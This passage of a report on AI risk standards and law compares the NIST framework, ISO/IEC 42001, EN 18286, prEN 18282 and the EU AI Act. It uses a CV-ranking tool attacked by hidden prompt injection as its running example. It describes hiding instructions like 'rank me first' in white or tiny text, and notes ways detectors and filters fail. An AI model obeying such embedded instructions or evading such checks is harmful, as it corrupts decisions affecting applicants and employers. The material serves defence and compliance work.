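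None of the seven subcategories mentions an input filter, an output check or a permission limit. NIST's introduction to MEASURE refers to "compensating, detective, deterrent, directive, and recovery controls", but only as options for an organisation that has to trade one quality of a system against another. MEASURE 1.2 is more useful because it calls for regular assessment of the "effectiveness of existing controls". A company that has installed a detector for hidden text should therefore keep checking that it works.

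Organisations have found incidents hard to handle. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, reports on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST's recent bulletins use where its earlier documents have "AI".) The participants discussed attacks on AI systems as well as malfunctions and misuse. NIST's list of future work covers matters that MANAGE 4.3 does not settle. It includes updating NIST's incident response guidelines, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

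### Suggested actions for generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, adds more specific advice. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. This one lists numbered, suggested actions under many of the subcategories and defines direct and indirect prompt injection. NIST prepared it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the profile remains in place.

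Nine of the actions come under MEASURE 2.7. The most relevant, MS-2.7-007, begins "Perform AI red-teaming to assess resilience against" several kinds of attack, and its examples include prompt injection, adversarial examples and data poisoning. Another calls for regular checks that security measures "remain effective and have not been compromised". Others include measuring how quickly the organisation carries out recommendations from security checks, and verifying that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) does not weaken the model's safeguards. Three of the nine mainly concern content provenance (where content came from and whether it is authentic), so they would not help a company whose hiring tool reads hidden instructions.

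All nine are ways of assessing or measuring security. The actions that describe runtime controls appear under other subcategories:

- MS-2.6-005: Check that the system is built to "monitor outputs and performance" and to recover from errors when security anomalies or threats appear.
- MG-3.2-005: "Implement content filters" against inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal or violent content. The filters can use fixed rules or other models to "flag problematic inputs and outputs".
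- MG-2.4-004: Set and regularly review "specific criteria that warrants the deactivation of GAI systems". ("GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI.)

A company building the hiring tool could use all three, with some adaptation. The filters in MG-3.2-005 are meant to stop a model from generating bad content, whereas the hiring tool needs to remove text from its input before scoring. A score based on a hidden instruction is arguably false content, but a filter that checked only for offensive language would miss it. MG-3.1-001 fits better because it gives "filtering GAI input and outputs" as an example of a control for third-party AI resources, which would include the language model the software company buys.

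NIST suggests no actions under MEASURE 2.4, which concerns monitoring in production. This is probably because its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mainly reflect those four topics. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later. Companies still have reason to treat monitoring as important, because MG-4.1-002 calls for procedures to monitor generative systems after deployment, particularly for certain risks, including cyber risks. An appendix also warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or may not match real conditions of use.

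### The taxonomy of attacks and the limits of defences

NIST's report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on AI systems and the available defences. It is the most technical of the documents that supplement the framework. It defines prompt injection as direct if the attacker is the system's primary user and indirect if the attacker is someone else. In the hiring system, the primary user is the recruiter, so an instruction in a CV is an indirect injection. The report lists hiding instructions in "non-visible portions of a resource" as a known technique.

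The defences it describes include many runtime controls, and most come with a drawback:

| Defence | How it would work on a CV | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Tags separate the CV from the employer's instructions | The model may still follow an instruction inside the tags |
| A detector based on a language model | A second model looks for instructions in the CV | Attackers can deceive the detector too, perhaps with the same wording |
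| Input modification | Software paraphrases the CV before scoring | It costs more and may change what the applicant wrote |
| Aggregation | The model scores several slightly altered copies, and the software combines the results | Each CV needs several model runs, and scores may become less accurate |
| Monitoring and response | Staff review logs and act against detected attacks | The first attacks may succeed before anyone responds |

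Aggregation works best against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, because changing a few characters breaks them. It would probably do less against a hidden sentence in ordinary English, which still makes sense with a few letters changed.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector may have "correlated failures" with the model it protects, especially if both are similar language models. Two defences that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their failures were independent. With correlated failures they would miss more. In the worst case, every instruction that manipulates the scoring model also evades the detector, so the detector stops none of these attacks.

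The report also describes two theoretical limits. If training leaves a model with any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, however small, there are prompts that can trigger it. Detecting adversarial examples is also as hard as classifying them correctly, so a detector isn't an easy way around the original problem. Neither result shows that a particular applicant will find a working prompt. According to the report, testing can close off many attacks and raise the effort required above what an attacker is willing or able to spend. Most job applicants would not spend weeks studying a filter, so even an imperfect defence could stop many of them.

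Because no defence offers full protection, the report advises application designers to consider building systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. They could divide the work between several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. In the hiring system, one model could read the CV and return only fixed fields, such as years of experience and degrees. A second model could then rank applicants by those fields without seeing the CV. An applicant could still make the first model report ten years of experience instead of two, but could not pass a free-form instruction such as "rank me first" to the second model.

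The report does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept. It advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, since many defences look strong in their first evaluation but fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released the initial public draft of a new edition, numbered SP 2400-102e2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version, and it describes research on the security of agents as still in its early stages.

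### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

Two further projects are meant to connect AI with the cybersecurity guidance that many organisations already follow. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as preliminary draft IR 8596 on 16 December 2025. It follows the outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a separate voluntary framework for all kinds of computer systems, so a security team could add AI to its existing work without starting from the AI RMF.

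The draft has three focus areas. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that "Secure" covers the cybersecurity problems an organisation faces when it brings AI systems into its environment. An employer installing a CV-ranking tool would start with this area. The other two cover the use of AI for defence and criminals' use of AI in attacks.

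Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, after a workshop earlier that month. NIST planned to release a fuller draft during 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The profile is therefore still a proposal, two steps from completion.

The control overlays would be more concrete than anything in the AI RMF. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular kind of system. The catalogue already contains controls for validating inputs, monitoring systems and limiting each user or program to the privileges it needs. An overlay for generative AI could specify what input validation means when the input is a CV written in ordinary language, which MEASURE 2.7 does not address.

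NIST gave an update on these overlays (COSAiS) at its January 2026 workshop. In May, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unofficial guide on ai-era.pages.dev, still listed the overlays for generative and agentic AI as expected in the second half of the year, with no date set. Final versions do not seem to exist yet. The overlays could eventually matter more than the framework to companies that supply the US government, because federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 catalogue for most of their systems.

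### The revision of the framework

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF, from January 2023, is still the current text. NIST states on the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising the framework, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. On the same page, NIST announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for another profile, which will cover critical infrastructure but not hiring tools.

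Part of the revision follows from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), an online excerpt, reports this instruction in a notice added later. The instruction could affect GOVERN 3, which concerns diversity in the workforce, and perhaps MEASURE 2.12 on environmental impact. It gives NIST no reason to change the subcategories on security, monitoring or shutdown. NIST may still make other changes, and any renumbering would make references to "MEASURE 2.7" in contracts and company policies out of date.

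### When the framework has legal effect

Ignoring the AI RMF does not by itself break any law. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report creates neither a legal requirement nor a defence under any law. But a legislature can refer to a NIST document in a statute and attach consequences to it, as Texas has done.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since 1 January 2026 and is enforced by the state's attorney general. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including feedback from others and adversarial or red-team testing. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. The other routes, including red-teaming, do not require compliance with a framework.

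The meaning of substantial compliance is unclear. The profile contains about 200 suggested actions, and NIST notes that not every action applies to every organisation. A company is unlikely to have to carry out all of them, but the statute gives no number or list of required actions. A sensible company would record which actions it considered, which it adopted and why it left out the rest. Since the statute refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST could change what Texas companies need to do by publishing a new one.

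The defence has limited value for the hiring system because the Texas prohibitions on private companies mostly require intent, such as deploying AI in order to discriminate unlawfully. An employer whose tool obeyed a hidden instruction without anyone's knowledge would probably not have violated the Act.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was broader. As originally passed, it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, whether or not they intended it. It offered a defence to those that discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise complied with a recognised framework, and it named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike under the Texas provision, a company that found the problem by red-teaming still had to comply with a framework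 to use the defence. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it, so companies should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 defence.

Both defences apply to violations of the state's own AI law. They do not show an EU authority that the hiring tool is secure, and they do not settle an applicant's claim under another law.

Voluntary guidance can also influence how regulators and courts judge whether a company was careful. KPMG (2026) expects the voluntary Cyber AI Profile may become a benchmark for cybersecurity diligence. The same could happen with MEASURE 2.7. If most vendors of hiring software test for prompt injection because NIST suggests it, a vendor that never tested for it will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

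## What ISO/IEC 42001 says, and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it applies to an organisation's processes, not its products. The company that makes the hiring tool can obtain a certificate if it assesses its risks methodically, acts on the results and keeps records of both. An organisation that claims conformity with the standard has to meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, whereas it can choose which parts of the NIST framework to use.

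Those clauses still leave most decisions about content to the organisation. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", according to its introduction, which also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Organisations can draw on other frameworks and international standards and on their own experience.

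### One risk from assessment to correction

The company first decides which of its activities the management system covers (clause 4.3) and sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks (6.1.1). Suppose the scope includes the hiring tool, and the security team has read about hidden instructions in CVs.

Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment method that gives consistent and comparable results when staff repeat it. The company uses it to estimate what would happen if a hidden instruction succeeded and, where applicable, how likely that is. It must consider the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. For example, an employer might cancel its contract, and a qualified applicant might lose an interview. The company then compares the risk with its criteria and decides how urgently to treat it.

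The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, whereas the AI Act counts only harm. A company could therefore focus on commercial risks without misusing the term. Clause 6.1.4 limits this by requiring an impact assessment that covers only the consequences for people and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The company must consider the results in its risk assessment.

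Under clause 6.1.3, the company chooses how to treat the risk and works out which controls it needs. It compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary controls. It can leave out Annex A controls it does not need and add its own. Here it adds software that compares each CV's extracted text with the visible page, because Annex A contains no such control.

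The company records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. For example, the company might include the control on event logs because staff need the logs to trace a strange ranking, and exclude the control on data preparation because the company trains no models. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

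Once the tool is in use, the company carries out the plan (8.1) and verifies that it works (8.3). It repeats the risk assessment (8.2) and the impact assessment (8.4) at planned intervals and around significant changes, such as a switch to another language model. Under clause 9.1 it decides what to measure, how and when. For example, it could measure the monthly share of CVs in which the software finds hidden text.

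Suppose a recruiter reports that an applicant with no relevant experience was ranked first, and staff find an instruction that the software missed. If this breaches one of the company's own requirements, it is a nonconformity under clause 10.2. The company must correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same problem exists elsewhere. It must then review whether the correction worked.

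### What clause 8.1 demands

Clause 8.1, on operational planning and control, is the part of the main text closest to runtime defence. The company must set criteria for the processes it needs and control the processes by those criteria. For CV scoring, one criterion could be that the model receives only text a recruiter can see, which the company would meet by using the comparison software. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a vendor's summary, notes that the company must also apply and monitor its AI-related controls. If they don't achieve the intended results, it must consider corrective action.

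The company needs enough evidence to be confident that its processes ran as planned. A log showing that the comparison ran on all 4,000 CVs received in a month would probably do. The company must also control the changes it plans and review the consequences of changes it did not intend. If the supplier of the language model updates it overnight and the new version follows hidden instructions more readily, the company has to limit the damage. The clause also requires the company to control external products and services that are relevant to its management system, including the language model.

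Clause 8.1 lets the company set its own criteria. It doesn't specify which attacks to consider, how many may succeed, or whether a safeguard should act before release or during operation. An auditor would find it hard to fault a company under this clause alone if its only criterion was a fast response time, but could ask why its risk assessment left out attacks.

In clause 8.1, "control the processes" means keeping each process within its criteria, which a weekly manual check might do just as well as an input filter. A vendor that cites the clause as a requirement for runtime controls has probably confused this sense of "control" with a technical safeguard.

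The criteria do bind the company once it has set them. If its plan requires the comparison to run on every CV, and staff turn it off during a busy week, the company has a nonconformity even if no applicant tried to cheat.

### The Annex A controls closest to runtime defence

Annex A is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, but a company may exclude a control if it gives a reason. Six of the controls relate most directly to attacks. The middle column gives their wording in shortened form.

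| Control | Requirement | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define and document the measures, with criteria for their use | The company tests the tool on manipulated CVs before each release |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define what ongoing operation needs, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Staff review scores that the visible CV does not support |
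| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at a minimum while the system is in use | The tool stores the text it extracted from each CV |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts | A rejected applicant can report a suspicious result |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Plan how to tell users about incidents | The company tells employers which rankings were false |
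| A.10.3 Suppliers | Have a process that keeps suppliers' products in line with the organisation's approach to responsible AI | The company asks the model's supplier for its test results on prompt injection |

None of the 38 controls mentions adversarial examples, prompt injection or any other adversarial input. A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 clearly apply during operation, and a company that has adopted A.6.2.8 must keep logging once the tool is live. But both controls are about observing the system. A company could adopt all six controls and see hidden instructions change its rankings without blocking any of those instructions, at least until its own criteria or clause 10.2 required a correction.

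The plan for communicating incidents under A.8.4 covers users, who are recruiters in this case. It need not include an applicant who lost an interview because of a false ranking, since the applicant is an interested party but not a user.

Annex B gives more specific guidance on implementing each control. For verification and validation, it mentions acceptable error rates. For event logs, it suggests recording the data the system processed, which here would be the text of the CV. For operation and monitoring, it advises organisations to consider security threats specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning, model stealing (copying a model without permission) and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs.

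The list of examples is open, so a company can add attacks that use hidden instructions. Still, the guidance on operation surprisingly leaves out evasion, which is an attack on a system in use, whereas poisoning usually happens earlier. Annex B also covers security during development only briefly. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*, part of an open guide to AI security, notes that section B.7.2 "briefly mentions" the risks to data at that stage.

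Companies must consider the guidance in Annex B, but they don't have to justify in the Statement of Applicability why they left any of it out. Annex C lists possible objectives, including robustness and security, but it is only informative and contains no requirements. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, nevertheless cites Annex C when it writes that the standard "mandates" a focus on fairness. Reading the security objective in the same way would wrongly suggest that the standard requires companies to resist attacks.

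### ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI systems

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 27090, is meant to give the detail that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. According to ISO27001security, an independent website on information security standards, the standard is expected to cover at least a dozen threats, including evasion, poisoning, model stealing and membership inference, with about a page on each, and to explain how to detect and mitigate them. An undated overview on the website still describes the standard as a draft, so companies should check ISO's catalogue for a published edition before citing it in a contract.

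Publishing ISO/IEC 27090 would not change what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, because the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 makes only one other document part of its requirements, the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company could use it to choose controls and tests but could not be certified against it.

### What an auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, such as BSI or DNV, that audit AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, with requirements on, for example, auditors' knowledge of AI and how long an audit should take.

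The first audit has two stages. Auditors review the company's documents and its readiness for the full audit, then check whether staff follow the documented processes. They return at least once a year and audit the whole system again before the three-year certificate expires. They work from samples of records, interviews and observation, so they may never look at a particular risk.

An auditor who did choose hidden instructions could trace that risk through the whole sequence described above. The company would have to produce the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability, the test report, some logs and the record in which managers accepted the residual risk. The auditor would not normally submit manipulated CVs to test the tool.

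Suppose again that 60 of the company's 149 test attacks succeed. If the company had set a limit of 2% and released the tool anyway, the auditor should record a nonconformity. But if managers had accepted a success rate of 40% on the grounds that few applicants try the trick, they might have followed every step correctly. The auditor could question whether that decision fits the company's AI policy, but couldn't overrule it by citing the standard, which sets no maximum success rate. The certificate therefore shows that the company has a working process, but that process can still produce a tool that is easy to attack.

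If a management system covers only part of a larger entity, the word "organization" in ISO/IEC 42001 refers only to that part. A vendor could obtain a certificate for the division that makes its customer service chatbot and mention it in a brochure for its hiring tool. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't allow certified companies to put the certification mark on a product, because buyers could think the product itself had passed a test.

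### EN 18286:2026, the standard for Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and EN 18286:2026 turns that requirement into a technical standard. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the drafters designed the standard specifically for Article 17, in response to a May 2023 request from the European Commission.

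CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. It was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The citation creates the presumption of conformity, and its date explains why the European Parliament's timeline dates the standard to October.

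The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The final edition may differ in detail. The last column below adds the main content or differences.

| Clause in the draft | Counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 | Content or difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1–4.3 General, regulatory requirements and scope | 4 Context of the organisation | The provider starts from its legal obligations |
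| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | None | The provider plans how it will meet each essential requirement, including cybersecurity |
| 4.5 Documented information | 7.5 Documented information | The documents have to serve auditors and authorities |
| 5 Management responsibility | 5 Leadership | Someone must be responsible for the system's threats and vulnerabilities |
| 6 Planning and 7 Support | 6 Planning and 7 Support | Quality objectives have to reflect regulatory requirements |
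| 8 Product realisation | 8 Operation | Test plans need limits or other measures for accepting results |
| 9 Operation and control | None | Covers suppliers, changes, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities |
| 10 Performance evaluation | 9 Performance evaluation and 10 Improvement | Reviews cover the effectiveness of risk controls |

The annex compares whole clauses, so it is only a rough guide to how much work a certified company has left. It shows no counterpart for the draft's clause 9, yet a note in the draft says part of that clause is identical to clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 also covers suppliers and changes, but in much less detail. The annex matches the two clauses numbered 8, but the difference between them is larger. The draft requires test procedures that others can reproduce, with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable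 and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more of this to the organisation.

Several of the additions would help against hidden instructions. Post-market monitoring has to be "active and systematic", use indicators to track how well the provider's safeguards work, and draw on feedback from affected people, who would include applicants. The provider must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, so it would have to decide whether one manipulated ranking is a breach or only a series of them. If the provider cannot monitor the tool without the employer's help, it must include in the instructions for use any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk.

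The draft also recommends that providers ask suppliers for "the absence of known vulnerabilities" and for disclosure of future ones. The first request fits language models as poorly as the similar rule in the Cyber Resilience Act does. Disclosure is more realistic, and it would give the hiring company some of the technical information that Punzi and colleagues found such companies may lack.

Under the draft, the provider has two days to report serious incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days to report deaths and 15 days to report all other serious incidents. The 15-day deadline would apply if a manipulated ranking led to unlawful discrimination.

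Like ISO/IEC 42001, draft EN 18286 does not name adversarial inputs, and its legal effect does not extend to them. Its Annex ZA, the part of a harmonised standard that matches clauses to legal requirements, lists most of Article 17, Article 72 on post-market monitoring and one sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation. It does not list Articles 9 and 15 as covered, and the entry for the risk management part of Article 17 applies only if the provider uses a separate system that complies with Article 9. A provider that follows EN 18286 must therefore show by other means that its hiring tool can withstand attacks. A draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is in preparation for this purpose.

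### Why ISO/IEC 42001 brings no presumption of conformity

Formally, ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, because ISO and IEC wrote it for use worldwide and not at the request of the European Commission. The citation of EN 18286 does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001, regardless of how much text the two documents share.

The standard's new European number may confuse buyers. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies had to adopt it by September. That makes it a European standard, but not automatically a harmonised one. The European edition reproduces the international text "without any modification" and has no Annex ZA, so it doesn't indicate which parts of the Act it might cover.

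More fundamentally, the European Commission objects that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act. The standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, and its definition of a requirement includes needs that are only "generally implied" by custom. The draft of EN 18286 removes that phrase, limits requirements to stated obligations and defines quality as compliance with the Act. It also defines risk in terms of harm to people, property or the environment. A company could therefore manage its risks well by ISO/IEC 42001's definitions while neglecting an applicant's fundamental rights under the draft's definitions.

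A certificate can still be evidence. The draft of EN 18286 allows providers to use "other standards" to meet the essential requirements, but they must document their measures and justify them with objective evidence. The hiring tool's provider could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 records to show that it reviews attacks regularly, but it would still need test results to show that the attacks fail.

### The case for certification

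Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that it makes companies look for risks they would otherwise miss. DQS, a certification body, lists adversarial attacks and data poisoning among the AI risks that call for specific security measures and model validation. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends threat modelling alongside the standard's risk and impact assessments. In threat modelling, a team works out how someone could attack each part of a system. AWS uses STRIDE, which has six categories of attack, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering. A team that applied STRIDE to the hiring tool's text extraction would probably identify hidden text as a form of tampering.

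Both companies have a commercial interest, since DQS sells audits and AWS sells the services it recommends as safeguards, but the argument is still plausible. A small software company with no security team may never have written down who would turn the tool off after an attack, and preparing for an audit forces it to decide. However, a company could get the same benefit by doing that work without paying for a certificate.

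Outside audits give certification an advantage over a vendor's own claim that it follows the NIST framework. Auditors return every year and can withdraw the certificate, so the company has a reason to keep its records and reviews up to date. Applicants can reword a hidden instruction in minutes, so a yearly audit is slow by comparison, but it may reveal that nobody has updated the detector since the previous audit.

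Companies that plan to meet EN 18286 can also reuse much of their ISO/IEC 42001 work, because the draft adapts that standard's provisions on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, presents EN 18286 as a clearer route to conformity with Article 17. A provider with a limited budget that sells only in the EU should therefore probably start with EN 18286. One that also sells elsewhere has more reason to meet both standards, since customers outside the EU may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

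EN 18286 is for providers only, but ISO/IEC 42001 also covers organisations that use AI, so an employer could include in its management system how recruiters check rankings and report strange ones. When choosing a hiring tool, the employer should ask the vendor for the scope of its certificate, the Statement of Applicability and the latest results of tests with manipulated CVs. If the vendor has no such results, it has never measured how often a hidden instruction works, even if it is certified.

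## The view that the AI Act requires controls during operation

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act can be read as requiring providers to run controls during the operation of any high-risk system that attackers can easily reach, such as a hiring tool that accepts CVs from strangers. The Act does not state this requirement explicitly, and no authority has enforced the two articles yet because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The case for this reading therefore depends on the Act's wording and, increasingly, on a draft European standard.

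### The argument from the Act

Article 15(5) lists measures to detect, respond to and control attacks as well as prevent them, and nobody can detect an instruction hidden in a CV before an applicant uploads it. A provider that did all its security work before release might prevent some attacks, but it could not notice the rest.

This gap matters because preventive measures are unlikely to stop every attack. Even a filter that stopped nine in ten hidden instructions would let about 200 a year reach a tool that handles 10,000 vacancies. Without a further check, the provider would not know which rankings to examine, or notice if the number getting through doubled because applicants had learned a new technique online.

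The Act's provisions on time also support this view. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, and Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process that draws on data from systems already in use. If a provider never checks for attacks such as hidden text, those data will contain little about them, and its risk assessment will understate the risk. The process therefore works poorly without some form of detection, although Article 9 does not prescribe a detector.

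Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which now seems to include monitoring. NIST's framework calls for staff to monitor AI systems in production, ISO/IEC 42001 has reference controls on monitoring and event logs, and hireEZ already runs two detectors for hidden text. None of this binds a provider under the AI Act, but it makes monitoring hard to dismiss as experimental. The state of the art supports a duty to monitor more clearly than a duty to install any particular defence, since neither the NIST framework's outcomes nor the ISO controls mention an input filter.

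Controls during operation do not have to be instantaneous. A hiring tool could check the day's CVs overnight, as long as recruiters saw the warnings before sending any rejections. A chatbot that can issue refunds would need a faster check, because it could send the money before an overnight check ran.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give reasons to doubt this view in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes that AI systems' risk profiles "remain relatively stable over time" after deployment, and they find that it focuses relatively little on the malicious misuse of AI agents. By contrast, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which supplements the Act, demands extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity.

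Gardhouse and colleagues write about agents, and misusing an agent is different from manipulating an employer's software as a job applicant. But if they are right about the assumption, the Act's drafters may not have expected that a provider would have to keep up with attackers for years. Those who read the Act as requiring controls during operation can answer that the duties on lifecycle performance and post-market monitoring apply regardless of what the drafters expected.

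### Five verbs for each type of attack

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, supports this view more specifically. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, wrote it at the European Commission's request to help providers implement Article 15(5). Only the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions are free to read, in an extract from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Standards bodies sell the full draft.

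According to the draft's headings, a provider identifies the relevant circumstances (clause 6), then the vulnerabilities, threats and risks (clauses 7 to 9). Clause 10, "Select and implement measures", has separate headings for "Prevent", "Detect", "Respond", "Resolve" and "Control" for each of the five types of attack in Article 15(5). The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has the same 25 headings.

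This structure suggests that the committee saw the five verbs as distinct tasks and expected each to have some content for every type of attack, including attacks on a system in use. The headings don't show whether the text below them sets requirements, which European standards mark with "shall", or only recommendations, marked with "should". The free extract stops before clause 10, so it doesn't show this either.

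The definitions are more informative. The middle column below shortens them.

| Term | Definition in the draft | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A measure to identify attacks or attempted attacks, which can take place during training, deployment or operation | Software flags a CV whose extracted text differs from the visible page |
| Control | A measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of threats or attacks over time | The tool holds back a shortlist that includes a flagged CV |
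| Model evasion | An attack that can alter a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs | A hidden line moves one applicant to first place |
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of training data, or of data the system uses or looks up during operation | Someone alters the records of past hires that the tool consults when it scores a CV |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions that an attacker embeds in data the system later processes as input | An applicant adds "rank me first" in white text |

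The definition of "control" is better evidence for this view than the definition of "detect", which also covers training and so does not by itself require anyone to detect attacks during operation. According to a note to the definition of "control", controls support the "continued operation" of the system within acceptable risk levels and can work continuously or conditionally. Engineers may design such a measure before release, but it has to take effect while the system is running. The definition also supports reading "control for" in Article 15(5) as limiting damage. One heading in CEN-CENELEC's version is "Control - Impact limitation", although the German edition omits the last two words.

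The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act does not. Its definition of indirect injection mentions documents as a possible source, so it clearly covers a CV with a hidden instruction. Such a CV also seems to meet the draft's broad definition of model evasion. If so, the measures against evasion in clause 10.3 would apply to it under all five verbs.

Clause 10.6 covers threats related to generative AI models, including large language models. It has no separate headings for the five verbs. It starts on page 35 and clause 11 starts on page 36, so it is little more than a page long at most. The provider of a hiring tool would probably want to read this clause first, but the free extract includes only its heading.

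### Testing and what the attacker knows

Clause 11, on verification and testing, includes the heading "Life cycle triggers", which suggests that certain events during a system's life should trigger new tests. That would be a useful addition, because Article 9(8) of the Act does not expressly require tests after release.

Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, covers identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows (11.5.4). Those assumptions can decide the result. Suppose the hiring tool removes white text from every CV. An applicant who doesn't know this will try white text and fail, but one who does will use one-point type instead. A provider that tested only white text could report that no attack succeeded, while a provider that also tested one-point type could report many successes against the same filter.

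The results are therefore comparable only if each provider states what its test attackers knew. The heading of 11.5.4 indicates that the draft addresses this problem, but not whether providers must assume a well-informed attacker or may assume an uninformed one.

Clause 11.9 is headed "Acceptance criteria", the conditions a system must meet to pass. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves its goal. If clause 11.9 set a maximum success rate for attacks, it would settle a question that Article 9 leaves to each provider. But the clause is less than a page long, and its text is not in the free extract either.

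### From a rejected draft to a planned standard

The committee had to rewrite the standard before it reached this stage. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission reviewed a working draft and found that it needed a series of improvements before it could become a harmonised standard. In December 2025 the drafting team was comprehensively redrafting it and hoped to finish a new version before Christmas.

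The Commission also confirmed that it would assess each standard it had requested before the standard went to public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. It therefore presumably examined the May 2026 version of prEN 18282 beforehand, but this does not mean it approved the text.

The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and anyone from a member country could comment through their national standards body. In June, the CEN-CENELEC catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. As of early December 2026, neither the result of the enquiry nor the comments appear to be public, so it is unclear which clauses drew objections or whether the draft will change.

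After publication, the Commission still has to assess the standard and cite it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about three months from adoption to citation. If prEN 18282 kept to its schedule and took as long, providers of hiring tools could rely on it from about April 2027, well before the high-risk rules apply to them. A failed enquiry or another rewrite could easily delay citation until those rules apply.

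### The dispute over the standard-making procedure

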